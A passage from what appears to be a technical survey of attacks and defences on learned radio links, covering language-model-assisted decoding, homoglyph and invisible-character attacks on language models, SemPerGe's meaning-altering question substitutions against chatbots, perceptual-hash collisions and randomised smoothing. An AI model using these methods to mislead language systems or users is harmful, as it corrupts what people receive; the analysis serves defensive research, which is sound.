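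*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) suggests one reason LDPC decoders might look safer than they are. When the signal is strong, the decoder's initial estimate of each bit is so certain that its calculations saturate, which makes ordinary gradient attacks difficult. An attack based on the structure of the code avoids this problem.

### Lost packets and damaged pictures

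The attack on the conventional link succeeds when the decoder can't satisfy the parity checks. The decoder reports this failure, so a receiver would normally discard the block and ask for another copy. On the learned link, the decoder outputs a badly damaged picture without reporting an error, although a receiver that monitors its noise level might notice the attack.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues don't model retransmission. An attacker who wants to block the picture permanently has to attack every copy, using power of 0.0075 per symbol, and after about 15 copies would have used as much power as one attack on the learned link. That is still little power for someone who only wants to stop traffic, since the sender also uses power and airtime on every copy. The paper's warning about conventional codes is worth taking seriously when the goal is to keep a link available.

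Getting a conventional receiver to accept a wrong picture is harder. The attacker has to push the signal close to a different valid codeword. For the 155-bit code with an ideal decoder, that would take a perturbation with a squared length of at least 20, about twice what it took to cause an error in the practical decoder. The wrong codeword must also pass the CRC, if there is one, and a MAC would stop the attack altogether. The paper doesn't measure how much power this attack needs, so its ratio of 14 compares a detected loss on the conventional link with undetected damage on the learned one.

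The ratio also depends on how much damage counts as success. At 15 decibels, the typical pixel error is about 45 grey levels out of 255. A receiver that ignored the signal and always showed the average colour of the collection would score about 12 decibels, so the target is close to losing the picture completely. On the conventional link, a milder target would hardly change the result, because the picture is either intact or lost. On the learned link, milder damage takes much less power. If the unattacked picture scores 30 decibels and the error grows as in the bound, the attack power would change roughly as follows:

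| Target quality | Learned link (estimate) | Conventional link |
|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 0.11 (measured) | 0.0075 (measured) |
| 20 dB | 0.024 | about 0.0075 |
| 25 dB | 0.003 | about 0.0075 |

By this estimate, the learned link would be easier to attack at 25 decibels. The exact crossover depends on the decoder, but Zhang, Shao and colleagues could find it by repeating their attack with several targets.

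None of these targets measures whether the picture's meaning has changed. Nan and colleagues found that interference can change a picture's label with little loss of quality, so an attacker who wants a specific misreading may not need to reduce the quality to anywhere near 15 decibels.

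## Text repaired by a language model, and text that reads differently to machines

A conventional receiver discards a picture it cannot decode and asks for another copy. It may be able to repair damaged text instead, because English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess a damaged word from its neighbours. Language models can also guess these words, and engineers have started to build them into receivers. If the guess is right, the message keeps its meaning even though many of its bits arrived wrong.

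### A language model inside the decoder

A conventional decoder treats every message as equally likely and looks for the one that best explains the received signal. For text this wastes information, because most strings of characters are gibberish. *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (Yue, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites Shannon's estimate that printed English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, while plain text files use 8 bits per character.

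A language model can estimate how likely each message m is before the signal arrives. This is its prior probability, P(m). If y is the received signal and c(m) is the codeword for m, the decoder chooses the message that maximises

P(y | c(m)) · P(m)

The first factor measures how well the message fits the signal, and the second measures how plausible the message is as text. If all messages are equally plausible, the formula gives the conventional decoder.

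Suppose a sender transmits either "The bridge is not open" or "The bridge is now open". The letters "t" (01110100) and "w" (01110111) differ in only two bits, and noise has blurred both. The signal fits "not" slightly better, but the language model expects "now":

```
         fit to signal   prior   product
"not"         0.6         0.2     0.12
"now"         0.4         0.8     0.32
```

The decoder chooses "now". If the prior is accurate, this choice will be right 73% of the time. But when the sender wrote "not", the receiver gets a fluent sentence that means the opposite.

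The prior reduces errors on average by making more of them on rare messages. If the sender uses no error-correcting code and the noise is as strong as the signal, the error rates for this pair are:

| Message sent | Signal alone | Signal and prior |
|---|---|---|
| "now" (80% of messages) | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| "not" (20% of messages) | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| All messages | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The overall error rate falls by about a quarter, but the rate for closed bridges more than doubles. The tradeoff is bad if the unusual messages are the important ones, as warnings often are.

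A real decoder can't compare every possible message, so it uses the language model to decide which ones to try. Yue, Vucetic and Li (2026), in *Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding*, describe a decoder called Sem-OSD that works on blocks of eight characters. In their example, the receiver already has "The cat is sleeping on t" and the next block arrives as "?e s?fa!". The language model gives "h" a probability of 96% for the first unreadable character and "o" 95% for the second. Sem-OSD mixes these estimates with the evidence from the channel:

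score = α · channel score + (1 − α) · language score

The designers choose α by experiment for each type of channel. The decoder then flips a few uncertain bits at a time, or swaps whole characters for others with high scores, and keeps the valid codeword with the best overall score. The design assumes that the earlier text in the sentence has no errors. In practice, a wrong word in one block would mislead the model in the next.

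The Sem-OSD paper reports a gain of 1.5 decibels over the same decoder without a language model. In later tests by Yue and colleagues, the gain was 0.9 decibels at a block error rate of one in a thousand, which would let the sender cut its power by about a fifth. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, the error rate was less than a tenth of the theoretical minimum for a code of this length. That minimum assumes unpredictable messages, so it doesn't apply to English text.

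The sender could instead compress the text and spend the saved bits on a stronger code. Yue and colleagues compared this approach, on 130-character messages, with a decoder that feeds language-model estimates into belief propagation. That decoder reached an error rate of one in a thousand at 2.8 decibels, while ordinary belief propagation needed 6.2. Compressing with DEFLATE, the method used in ZIP files, closed most of the gap but still needed 1.2 decibels more than the language-model decoder. DEFLATE compresses such short messages poorly, though. It used 6.4 bits per character, while a compressor driven by the same kind of language model used 4.8. The paper gives no error rate for that compressor with a correspondingly stronger code, so the language-model decoder's advantage over compression may be smaller than 1.2 decibels.

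Current mobile networks aren't ready for such decoders. They encrypt data, and sometimes compress it, before adding the error-correcting code, so the decoder works on bits that look random. A receiver that knows the keystream could account for the encryption during decoding, but Yue and colleagues note that no standard interface gives the keystream to the channel decoder.

### Short segments and repeated guesses

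Repair works best when the damage is confined to a small part of the text. In *Short Wins Long*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore split each sentence into segments with separate short codes. If one segment fails, the language model can rebuild it from the others, whereas a failure in a single long code usually turns the whole sentence to gibberish.

Yue and colleagues compared a single 1,024-bit codeword with four 256-bit codewords, each carrying 16 characters. At 0 decibels, the embedding similarity between the sent and received sentences was 0.04 for the long code and 0.70 for the repaired segments. Above about 1.3 decibels, the long code delivered more error-free sentences. The score of 0.04 makes the long code look worse than it would be in use, because a normal receiver would discard the failed text.

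A similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that the model usually finds the missing words. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Correction and Decoding for Short Block Codes*, measured how often a simple repair restored the exact text when just one segment had failed, at 1.5 decibels:

| Length of each segment | Exact repairs |
|---|---|
| 4 characters | 89.8% |
| 8 characters | 63.5% |
| 16 characters | 22.7% |

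With four segments per sentence, more than three quarters of the repairs contained at least one mistake. Most of the similarity must come from the segments that arrived intact.

*ICL-SEC* (Wang, Liew and Du, 2026) alternates between the channel decoder and a language model. The decoder first estimates the probability of each word. The receiver keeps the high-probability words and leaves gaps for the rest, as in "There … a beach with palm … and clear blue water". The language model suggests words for the gaps, the receiver converts these into prior probabilities for individual bits, and the decoder runs again. Every recovered word gives the model more context for the remaining gaps.

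At 1.5 decibels, the ordinary decoder got one bit in 35 wrong. Using the language model once reduced this to one in 530, and repeating the exchange reduced it to one in 116,000. Much of the gain comes from the receiver treating a word as certain, and never revising it, once it passes the confidence threshold. When the receiver could revise every word, some words kept switching between accepted and rejected, and the word error rate was 26 times as high. However, a wrong word that passes the threshold stays in the text and becomes context for its neighbours.

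Two other features of the method could change meaning without affecting the reported error rates much. The receiver can output only words in its vocabulary, so it can't reproduce a surname or product code that isn't there, however clear the signal. The sender also strips out punctuation, and a language model puts it back at the other end. The sender therefore transmits the same bits for "No survivors found" and "No, survivors found", and the bit error rate doesn't count a wrongly placed comma.

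### Packets with damaged contents

Ordinary internet protocols keep most damaged text away from a language model. TCP and UDP, the two main transport protocols, compute a checksum over each packet's header and contents. If the checksum fails, UDP discards the packet and TCP sends it again. In *SITP*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol that passes damaged contents on to the decoder. Its checksum covers only the header, and so does the CRC at the data-link layer, which carries the packet over each link.

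In simulations with photographs of animals' faces, SITP produced better pictures than UDP at every signal strength, and better ones than TCP when the signal was weak. SITP checks only the header, an option that UDP-Lite, specified in 2004, already offered for sound and video.

SITP leaves text for future work, and text tolerates bit errors less well than images do. A wrong bit in a picture's features may shift a colour slightly, but in plain text it always produces a different character. The receiver also can't tell which packets are damaged, because nothing checks their contents. It would be safer to keep a CRC over the contents and deliver the packet with a warning when the CRC fails, so that the language model can be told which words may be wrong.

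### Fluent but wrong

Repair can hide damage that would otherwise be obvious. In an example from Hao and colleagues, the sentence "A lady in a blue shirt and hat" loses its first eight characters to noise. The language model replaces the gibberish and produces "A girl in a blue shirt and hat". Someone who saw the gibberish would know something was missing, but someone who saw only the repaired sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

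Sometimes the context can't supply the missing word. *Short Wins Long* gives the example "The patient requires antibiotics." If noise destroys the last word, many treatments would fit. Numbers and names are often just as hard to guess. Yue and colleagues warn that a wrong number or negation can invert a command.

Similarity scores don't reliably reveal such mistakes. ROUGE-L, one of the scores Hao and colleagues use, measures the longest sequence two texts share. "The bridge is now open" and "The bridge is not open" share 21 of 22 characters, so they score about 95% when compared character by character. Without retransmission, the best system that Hao and colleagues tested at 0 decibels averaged 97.4%. Even with an average that high, some sentences could have reversed their meaning.

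The test material is also easy. Hao and colleagues trained and tested their models on SNLI, a collection of short English sentences that mostly describe everyday scenes. Without training on SNLI, the standard version of their language model gave almost no improvement. Messages full of part numbers or drug doses would probably be much harder to repair.

### Comparing a repair with the signal

The received signal still contains evidence about the damaged words, and a receiver can use it to test the language model's guesses. Hao and colleagues have the model propose 20 versions of the damaged text. The receiver encodes each version as the sender would have done and computes its distance from the signal:

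distance = sum of |yᵢ| over all bits i where the version and the signal disagree

Here |yᵢ| is the strength of the received value, so contradicting a clear bit adds more to the distance than contradicting a faint one. The receiver keeps the version with the smallest distance.

This can succeed after the ordinary decoder has failed on the same signal. The ordinary decoder considers every codeword, including those that stand for gibberish, and noise can make one of those the closest to the signal. The true text may still be the closest of the 20 plausible versions.

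The error-correcting code also magnifies small differences in wording. "Not" and "now" differ in two bits as plain text. In the code that *Short Wins Long* uses for eight-character segments, any two different segments differ in at least 22 of the 128 transmitted bits. When "not" is sent and the noise is as strong as the signal, the code reduces the chance that "now" fits the received signal better from 7.9% to at most one in 700,000. The chance is higher for segments that need repair, because they were the most affected by noise, but the signal can still often outweigh a misleading prior.

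Simple repair reduced the signal strength needed for a given error rate by about 0.4 decibels, and comparing candidates with the signal doubled the reduction to 0.8 decibels. Hao and colleagues identify two ways the comparison can fail. The true text may not be among the candidates, which seems most likely for words the context doesn't predict, such as "antibiotics". The signal may also be too weak to tell the candidates apart.

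They use the same comparison to calculate a confidence score for each segment, and the receiver asks the sender for more data on the segments with the lowest scores. The score replaces the CRC, which adds a lot of overhead to short segments. An 8-bit CRC would take up half of a 16-bit segment. The score is useful against noise but not against an attacker, who could get a high score by sending a clear signal that carries a different sentence.

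One CRC for the whole sentence would keep an exact check with less overhead. For a 64-character sentence, a 32-bit CRC adds about 6% to the data. If the sender computes it over the original text and the receiver checks it after repair, it will always detect a swap of "lady" for "girl", because a 32-bit CRC detects any change confined to 32 consecutive bits. A MAC would also detect forgeries, but a 128-bit tag adds 25%, and a language model can't help repair a tag because its bits look random. Both checks would also reject harmless rewordings, so they don't suit a user who needs only the gist.

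### Plausibility tests beside a CRC

Yue and colleagues suggest that a receiver could use a language model as a second check. The receiver would compute the text's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the words low probability, and request another copy if the perplexity was too high. To go undetected, an error would then have to pass the CRC and also leave the text plausible, which they argue is far rarer than passing the CRC alone.

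They don't measure the benefit, but the argument is sound for random damage. An 8-bit CRC misses about one random error pattern in 256, and most of those would produce gibberish that a language model could easily recognise.

The test is much less useful for text that a language model has repaired, because the repair makes the text plausible. In the bridge example, the wrong message would have a lower perplexity than the right one. The receiver should therefore run the test before any repair, on the output of a decoder that doesn't use the language model. Even then, the test may reject correct but unusual messages, such as serial numbers or foreign names. It also gives little protection against an attacker, who can write a plausible sentence and compute its CRC.

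### Characters that look the same

An attacker can also write text that people and machines read differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many characters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts, but the common UTF-8 encoding stores the Latin letter as the byte 61 and the Cyrillic letter as the two bytes D0 B0 (in hexadecimal). Other characters, such as the zero-width space, are invisible. A word containing any of these characters can look ordinary to a person but may reach a language model as an unfamiliar string of tokens.

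Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Bad Characters* (2021) that one hidden change to the input text could make a vulnerable language system noticeably worse and that three could make most systems useless. They tested translation systems and text classifiers that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

If the attacker is the author, the text is valid Unicode, and it passes a CRC, a hash and a signature check just as an altered photograph does. If the attacker changes someone else's text in transit, a MAC exposes the change, which a human reader would miss because the two versions look identical on screen.

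A receiver can delete unnecessary invisible characters and flag words that mix alphabets before passing the text to the model. Standard Unicode normalisation is not enough, because it leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged.

### Natural-sounding substitutions

*SemPerGe*, by Anjum, Mitra and colleagues, describes an attack that alters questions on their way to a chatbot. "How to increase my height?" becomes "How to increase my weight?", and a question about Lake Merritt becomes one about Lake Tahoe. One language model finds the most important words, such as names and symptoms, and a second replaces them with words that fit the grammar but aren't synonyms. The attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot's internals.

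The attack succeeded on 91.71% of general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4 answering, and on 86.19% of medical questions, with a specialised model answering. None of four older methods succeeded on more than 13.25% of the general-knowledge questions or 7.03% of the medical ones. Anjum and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original was below 0.99. This threshold is lenient enough to count harmless rewordings as successes. In their examples, a harmless rewording of the correct answer and the false claim that Germany uses the Canadian dollar scored almost the same, one 0.89 and the other 0.91. They checked borderline cases by hand, which should have removed some false successes.

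The comparison with older methods is also unfair. Those methods split words ("hei ght") or substitute synonyms while trying to preserve the meaning for a human reader, whereas SemPerGe changes the meaning for everyone. A chatbot that gives advice about weight when asked about weight hasn't misread the question. The older methods' low success rates are better evidence about how the models read, and suggest that small changes in wording rarely altered the answers. But those attacks used the much older GPT-2 to choose their changes, so better-chosen changes might alter more answers.

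*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) makes a related criticism of attacks on text classifiers, arguing that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid substitutions is worth much more than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words. Anjum and colleagues' attack on classifiers has a similar problem. They changed a complaint that a television service "is crap" to say that it "is good", and counted the new label as a success.

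Their chatbot experiment does contain one real machine error. The simulated link sends short summaries, and GPT-4 expands them at the other end. When the attacker changed "Germany" to "Canada" in a question about currency, the chatbot correctly answered "Canadian dollar". The user's decoder expanded this to say that Germany uses the Canadian dollar, presumably because it had the original question as context. This made the answer fit the question and removed the only clue that something was wrong. Of 40 people shown original questions with answers from the attack, 95% found that the answers fitted the context.

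Anjum and colleagues call the resulting mismatch "undetectable by bit-level integrity checks". A CRC would miss it, but a MAC would detect it, as it would detect replaced image tokens. They leave encryption out of their analysis and don't test authentication. A plausibility test would probably not help, since the altered questions scored 0.970 and 0.945 out of 1 for grammar.

The attacker also has to be fast, because the plan is to jam the original message and send the altered one before the sender tries again. Generating the altered text took 0.15 seconds for general questions and 0.74 seconds for medical ones, not counting transmission. According to Yue and colleagues, the round trip for a retransmission takes milliseconds in mobile networks, so the attacker would have to jam many attempts in a row. On satellite links it can take seconds, which would leave enough time.

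## Checks that try to test meaning

A hash or MAC check also rejects changes that don't affect meaning. Resaving a photograph of a stop sign at a slightly lower JPEG quality completely changes its SHA-256 digest, although the sign looks the same. A check on meaning would have to accept the resaved file but reject one in which the stop sign had become a speed limit sign.

Such a check usually reduces each item to a short description h(x), and accepts a received item x′ if

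d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ τ

where d is a distance and τ is the tolerance. This doesn't work with a cryptographic hash, because the digests of similar files are no closer together than those of unrelated files.

The designer therefore has to decide which changes matter, and a simple distance can be a poor way to do this. In the earlier example of the small grey picture, any limit on pixel distance that accepts the brightened 3 also accepts the 3 that was turned into an 8. A neural network can learn a better measure than pixel distance, but an attacker can then search for changes that mislead that network.

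### A summary on a second channel

*SignDeepSC* protects text sent over a learned radio link by also sending a summary of it on a separate channel, such as another frequency band. It builds on DeepSC, which encodes each word as 128 numbers and sends them as 16 radio values. SignDeepSC adds a network that condenses the numbers for the whole sentence into a single list of 128, called a semantic signature. The sender transmits this signature as 16 more values. For a 30-word sentence, the extra bandwidth is 16 / (30 × 16), or 3.3%.

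This is not a digital signature. It involves no key, and the receiver doesn't use it to accept or reject anything. Instead, the decoder uses it to repair the sentence. The receiver cuts the 128 numbers into eight pieces and turns each piece into a reference vector. At every layer, the decoder works out which references matter most for each word and combines them into a weighted average A. It then mixes A with its current estimate X:

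new estimate = (1 − g) · X + g · A

A small network sets g to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training g is about 0.88, so the decoder already relies heavily on the signature. During training, the designers replaced the main signal with pure noise, at first 70% of the time, so that the decoder would learn to use the signature alone. They did not train the decoder on attacks.

The last component, a scrambler, shuffles the sentence's features before transmission. It derives the order from the signature by comparing 16 pairs of numbers, writing a 1 if the later number is larger and a 0 otherwise. If it compared neighbours in the list 5, 9, 7, 8, it would write 101. Slight noise might turn the list into 5.3, 8.8, 7.1, 8.2, which still gives 101. The sender and receiver therefore usually derive the same order, and the receiver can reverse the shuffle. The designers acknowledge that the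 scrambler offers no cryptographic security.

The tests used English sentences from the European Parliament and an attacker who knows the main link but can't reach the signature. The attacker could change each transmitted value by up to 0.7. If the values have an average power of 1, the largest attack has about half the signal's power, much more than in the Magmaw experiments. The results below are for plain random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the original, and 1 is a perfect score.

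| System | BLEU, no attack | BLEU, fast gradient sign | BLEU, PGD | Embedding similarity, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSC | 0.739 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| DeepSC with adversarial training | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.093 | 0.614 |
| SemRECT, which rebuilds damaged features | 0.764 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.532 |
| SignDeepSC | 0.833 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.659 |

SignDeepSC did best throughout, but it lost two thirds of its BLEU score under attack. On a fading channel under PGD, its BLEU score was 0.237 and its similarity was 0.646. That similarity is less impressive than it looks, because a crippled version of the system with a BLEU score of zero reached 0.41.

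The comparison with DeepSC and its adversarially trained version also favours SignDeepSC, because it receives its signature through a channel the attacker can't tamper with, while the other two get no side information. The adversarially trained version was trained on perturbations of at most 0.1, a seventh of the size used in the test.

PGD damaged every system except SignDeepSC more than the one-step attack did. One likely reason is that the attacker's gradient leaves out the signature and the scrambler, so more steps may not help. In a separate test of the components on the fading channel, the full system scored higher under PGD (0.537) than under the one-step attack (0.375), which suggests that PGD was poorly aimed.

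That 0.537 is also more than twice the main result of 0.237 for what appears to be the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The score without the scrambler was 0.226, so the scrambler more than doubles the system's resistance if 0.537 is correct, but adds almost nothing if 0.237 is.

### Attacks on the summary

The designers also let the attacker perturb the signature channel. With changes of at most 0.1 to the signature, PGD cut the BLEU score on the fading channel from 0.238 to 0.050. Raising the limit to 0.7 cut it only slightly further, to 0.042. An attacker who can make even small changes to the signature can therefore remove most of the protection.

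They suggest protecting this channel with frequency hopping or encryption. Encryption alone wouldn't stop an attacker from interfering with the signal, as the Magmaw experiments showed. Sending the signature as bits, with an error-correcting code and a MAC, would be safer. At 8 bits per value, its 16 values would take 128 bits, and a 128-bit MAC tag would double that.

A MAC would expose a forged signature but wouldn't stop jamming. When the designers removed the signature from the trained system, the BLEU score fell to 0.004 even without an attack. An attacker who blocks the 16 signature values could therefore make the other 480 useless.

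If someone alters the sentence before the sender encodes it, the summary describes the altered sentence, and the decoder uses that summary to steer its output towards the wrong meaning. The designers did not test this, but it follows from how the sender computes the signature. A summary that a trusted author made from the original sentence might help, provided it distinguished "the bridge is not open" from "the bridge is now open". Average BLEU and similarity scores don't show whether it would make that distinction.

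### Perceptual hashes

Online platforms have for years checked pictures with perceptual hash functions, which give similar pictures similar hashes. This lets a platform recognise a known illegal image after someone has resized or recompressed it. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, developed in 2009, is the best-known example.

The software resizes the picture to a standard size, extracts features and turns them into a short string. In NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, a neural network extracts the features. The software then multiplies them by a fixed matrix and records the sign of each of the 96 results as one bit. The software can compare two such hashes by counting the bits that differ. With a tolerance of 20%, they match if at most 19 bits differ.

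PhotoDNA has no neural network. Its 1,152 bits represent 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often compare two hashes a and b by their Euclidean distance:

distance = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

A threshold of 150 allows a typical difference of 150/√144, or 12.5, in each number.

An attacker who wants to upload a banned picture needs to alter it so that its hash no longer matches, which researchers call evasion. If a receiver used the hash to check that a picture had kept its meaning, the attacker would instead need a different picture whose hash matches, which is called a collision.

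NeuralHash soon proved vulnerable to both. It was already in iOS 14.3, and someone had reverse-engineered it by 18 August 2021. Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported the first collision and early tests in which the hash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) described two collisions between ordinary, unaltered pictures. A picture of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode worm. Such collisions were rare, since the search covered 1.43 million ImageNet pictures, or about a trillion distinct pairs. But with an ideal 96-bit hash, one would expect to need about 2⁴⁸ pictures to find a collision.

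Struppek and colleagues then studied deliberate attacks, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel recount in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Struppek's team altered pictures imperceptibly to give them the hash of a different picture. They also used hashes to guess what kind of picture each came from, and succeeded up to 52% of the time in some categories. The hash therefore leaks information about the picture, which a cryptographic hash is designed to avoid.

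According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that it would take no further step until an account had 30 matches, and that a second, secret hash on its servers and a human reviewer would then check the results. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that a second hash helps only if pictures that collide under the first are unlikely to collide under the second. That may not be true if both networks have learned similar features. Apple later withdrew the scanning plan, though NeuralHash remains on its devices.

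### How tolerant should a hash be?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces. NeuralHash produced its first collision between different-looking pictures after about 70,000 photographs. Faces resemble one another, and 30 of the hash's 96 bits took the same value in more than 65% of the pictures. For collisions between faces, NeuralHash was only about as good as an ideal 31-bit hash. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no collisions between different-looking pictures. Apple reproduced the results.

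With PhotoDNA, they tested two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended:

| Largest distance accepted | Pairs of different faces that matched | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | about 24% |
| 175 | 32 | about 18% |

Raising the threshold catches more near-duplicates but also accepts more wrong pictures. The miss rates may overstate PhotoDNA's errors, because the near-duplicates included separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, and PhotoDNA is designed to recognise copies.

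The false matches matter more as the number of comparisons grows. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that, at a threshold of 175, 16% of the pictures in a collection of 100 million such pictures would falsely match at least one other. But 32 false matches among about 20 billion pairs is a rate of one in 640 million. For a receiver that compares one picture with one reference, deliberate collisions are a much bigger concern than accidental ones.

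Studies disagree about how easily attackers can evade perceptual hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Facebook's open PDQ significantly robust, partly because the hashes vary randomly. But *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could evade all three and make them produce false matches.

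The attacker's knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, evaded NeuralHash in every test with full access to it, but in only 35.2% of tests when they could only query it. They also allowed large changes, typically about 11 grey levels per pixel value at the smallest of their three limits and about 52 at the largest, which would badly damage most pictures.

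Their defence, DualShield, combines two methods. Before publishing a picture, its owner alters it slightly so that later copies match it more reliably. When someone uploads a possible copy, the platform adds random noise to both pictures thousands of times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. Across eight hashes, the vote alone reduced the average success rate of attacks with full access from 98.6% to 43.8%, and the two methods together reduced it to 11.8%.

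This protection made one hash, SSCD, miss 23.6% of harmlessly edited copies, up from 0.5%, mainly after cropping and rotation. Sun and colleagues call the alteration before publication imperceptible, but for two of the hashes the structural similarity to the original was only 0.70 and 0.73, and they also describe visible differences in texture.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

The majority vote also provides a mathematical guarantee, through a technique called randomised smoothing. The defender adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer. If p is above one half, no change δ to the input with a length below

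R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps with the old one, which limits how far the probability of the original answer can fall. At worst it becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

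This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the classifier only through p, so the method works with any classifier. When there are several possible answers, a bound on the probability q of the second most common one can give a larger radius. *Position* (2025) states it as

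R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Sun and colleagues' settings provide an example. They used σ = 0.10 and 5,000 noisy comparisons, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Even if all 5,000 comparisons agree, p may be slightly below 1, so they used a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence:

```
p ≥ 0.001^(1/5,000) = 0.99862
R = 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) = 0.10 × 2.993 = 0.2993
```

Seven of the eight hashes had an average radius of 0.2993, the largest that 5,000 comparisons can certify, so the figure reflects the number of comparisons more than any difference between the hashes. With 500,000 comparisons, the maximum would rise only to about 0.42.

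The radius is tiny for a 512-by-512-pixel picture, which has 786,432 values. It covers a change of 76 grey levels to a single value, or of one level to about 5,800 values. The standard attack budget of eight levels on every value allows a change 93 times as long as the radius. In practice, the defended hashes resisted many attacks far beyond the radius, but the guarantee doesn't cover those attacks.

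### Why a radius does not certify meaning

The guarantee ensures that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. A hash that matched every pair of pictures would have an unlimited radius but be useless. One hash in Sun and colleagues' tests came close to this. It was a version of CertPHash, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained specifically to give provable guarantees. It had the maximum radius and no successful attacks under DualShield, but it also matched 100% of unrelated pairs. Sun and colleagues used the same matching threshold for all eight hashes, so this version might do better with its own threshold.

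A radius also treats all changes of equal length alike. In the example of the grey 3, turning the digit into an 8 is a change of length 0.68, while brightening the picture, which leaves the digit the same, is a change of length 1.25. If a smoothed classifier labels the original as "3" with a certified radius of 1, it is guaranteed to label the 8 as "3" too, but the guarantee doesn't cover the brightened 3.

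Researchers are trying to certify other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) derives a joint guarantee for inputs that combine continuous values, such as pixels, with discrete ones, such as words. Separate guarantees for the picture and the text are not enough when an attacker can change both. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) targets semantic changes. Somebody still has to define which changes the guarantee covers, and a guarantee for small rotations does not cover a replaced road sign.

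### Certifying a semantic link

No semantic communication link with a certified radius seems to have appeared by December 2026. The survey of AI defences by Zhang and colleagues treats certification as an open problem because the assumptions behind randomised smoothing rarely hold from end to end in a wireless system. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* lists defences for learned links, such as adversarial training, filtering and purification, but these have only experimental support.

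A rough calculation suggests what smoothing could offer. Suppose a DeepJSCC receiver gets 256 symbols with an average power of 1 and classifies the decoded picture. It adds its own noise 10 decibels below the signal, which gives each part of a complex symbol a standard deviation of 0.22, and repeats the decoding 5,000 times. If every run gives the same label, then

R = 0.2236 × 2.993 = 0.669

attack power per symbol < 0.669² / 256 = 0.0017

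The guarantee covers only attacks at least about 28 decibels weaker than the signal. The weakest attack in the Magmaw experiments was 20 decibels weaker than the signal, which makes it nearly six times as powerful as the strongest attack covered. The receiver would also have to decode each picture 5,000 times, and the added noise might make the label less accurate. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the label, not the rest of the picture.

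### Which defence helps where

The four defences work at different points. This table assumes that the attacker has neither the authentication key nor control of the defence itself:

| Where interference enters | Keyed authentication | Semantic summary | Perceptual hash | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, before encoding | Detects changes only if a trusted party tagged the original | No help if made from the altered source | Can detect large changes if the receiver has a trusted hash of the original | Keeps the decision the same for changes within the radius |
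| Bits or tokens in transit | Detects any change | May repair damage if the summary arrives intact | Can detect a very different picture if the hash arrives intact | Little help, since a swap can exceed the radius |
| Analogue radio signal | Cannot cover symbols that carry no bits | Repairs some damage in simulations | Can detect a very different picture, but must tolerate channel noise | Could cover very weak attacks |
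| Receiver's model or shared context | Detects forged files and updates, but not poisoned ones with a valid tag | Little help if the repair uses the same model or context | Can detect a wrong picture if the hash function is unaffected | No help, because the guarantee assumes a fixed model |

For replaced tokens, a MAC is the obvious choice, since a tolerant check would let the attacker make some changes. The other methods are more useful where an exact match is impossible or the sender has already tagged the wrong content. A plausibility test on text has a similar role, but it compares a message with a language model's predictions rather than with the original.

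A designer could combine a perceptual hash with a MAC on a DeepJSCC link. The sender would hash the original picture and send the hash and its tag over a small digital channel. The receiver would hash the decoded picture and compare the two hashes. With a 96-bit hash and a 128-bit tag, this would take 224 bits per picture before error correction. The MAC would prevent an attacker from replacing the reference hash, as an attacker can with SignDeepSC's unprotected signature. The attacker would have to make the receiver decode a picture with a different meaning but a similar hash. Struppek and colleagues' collisions show that this is possible with image files, but it would probably be harder with a signal added over the air.
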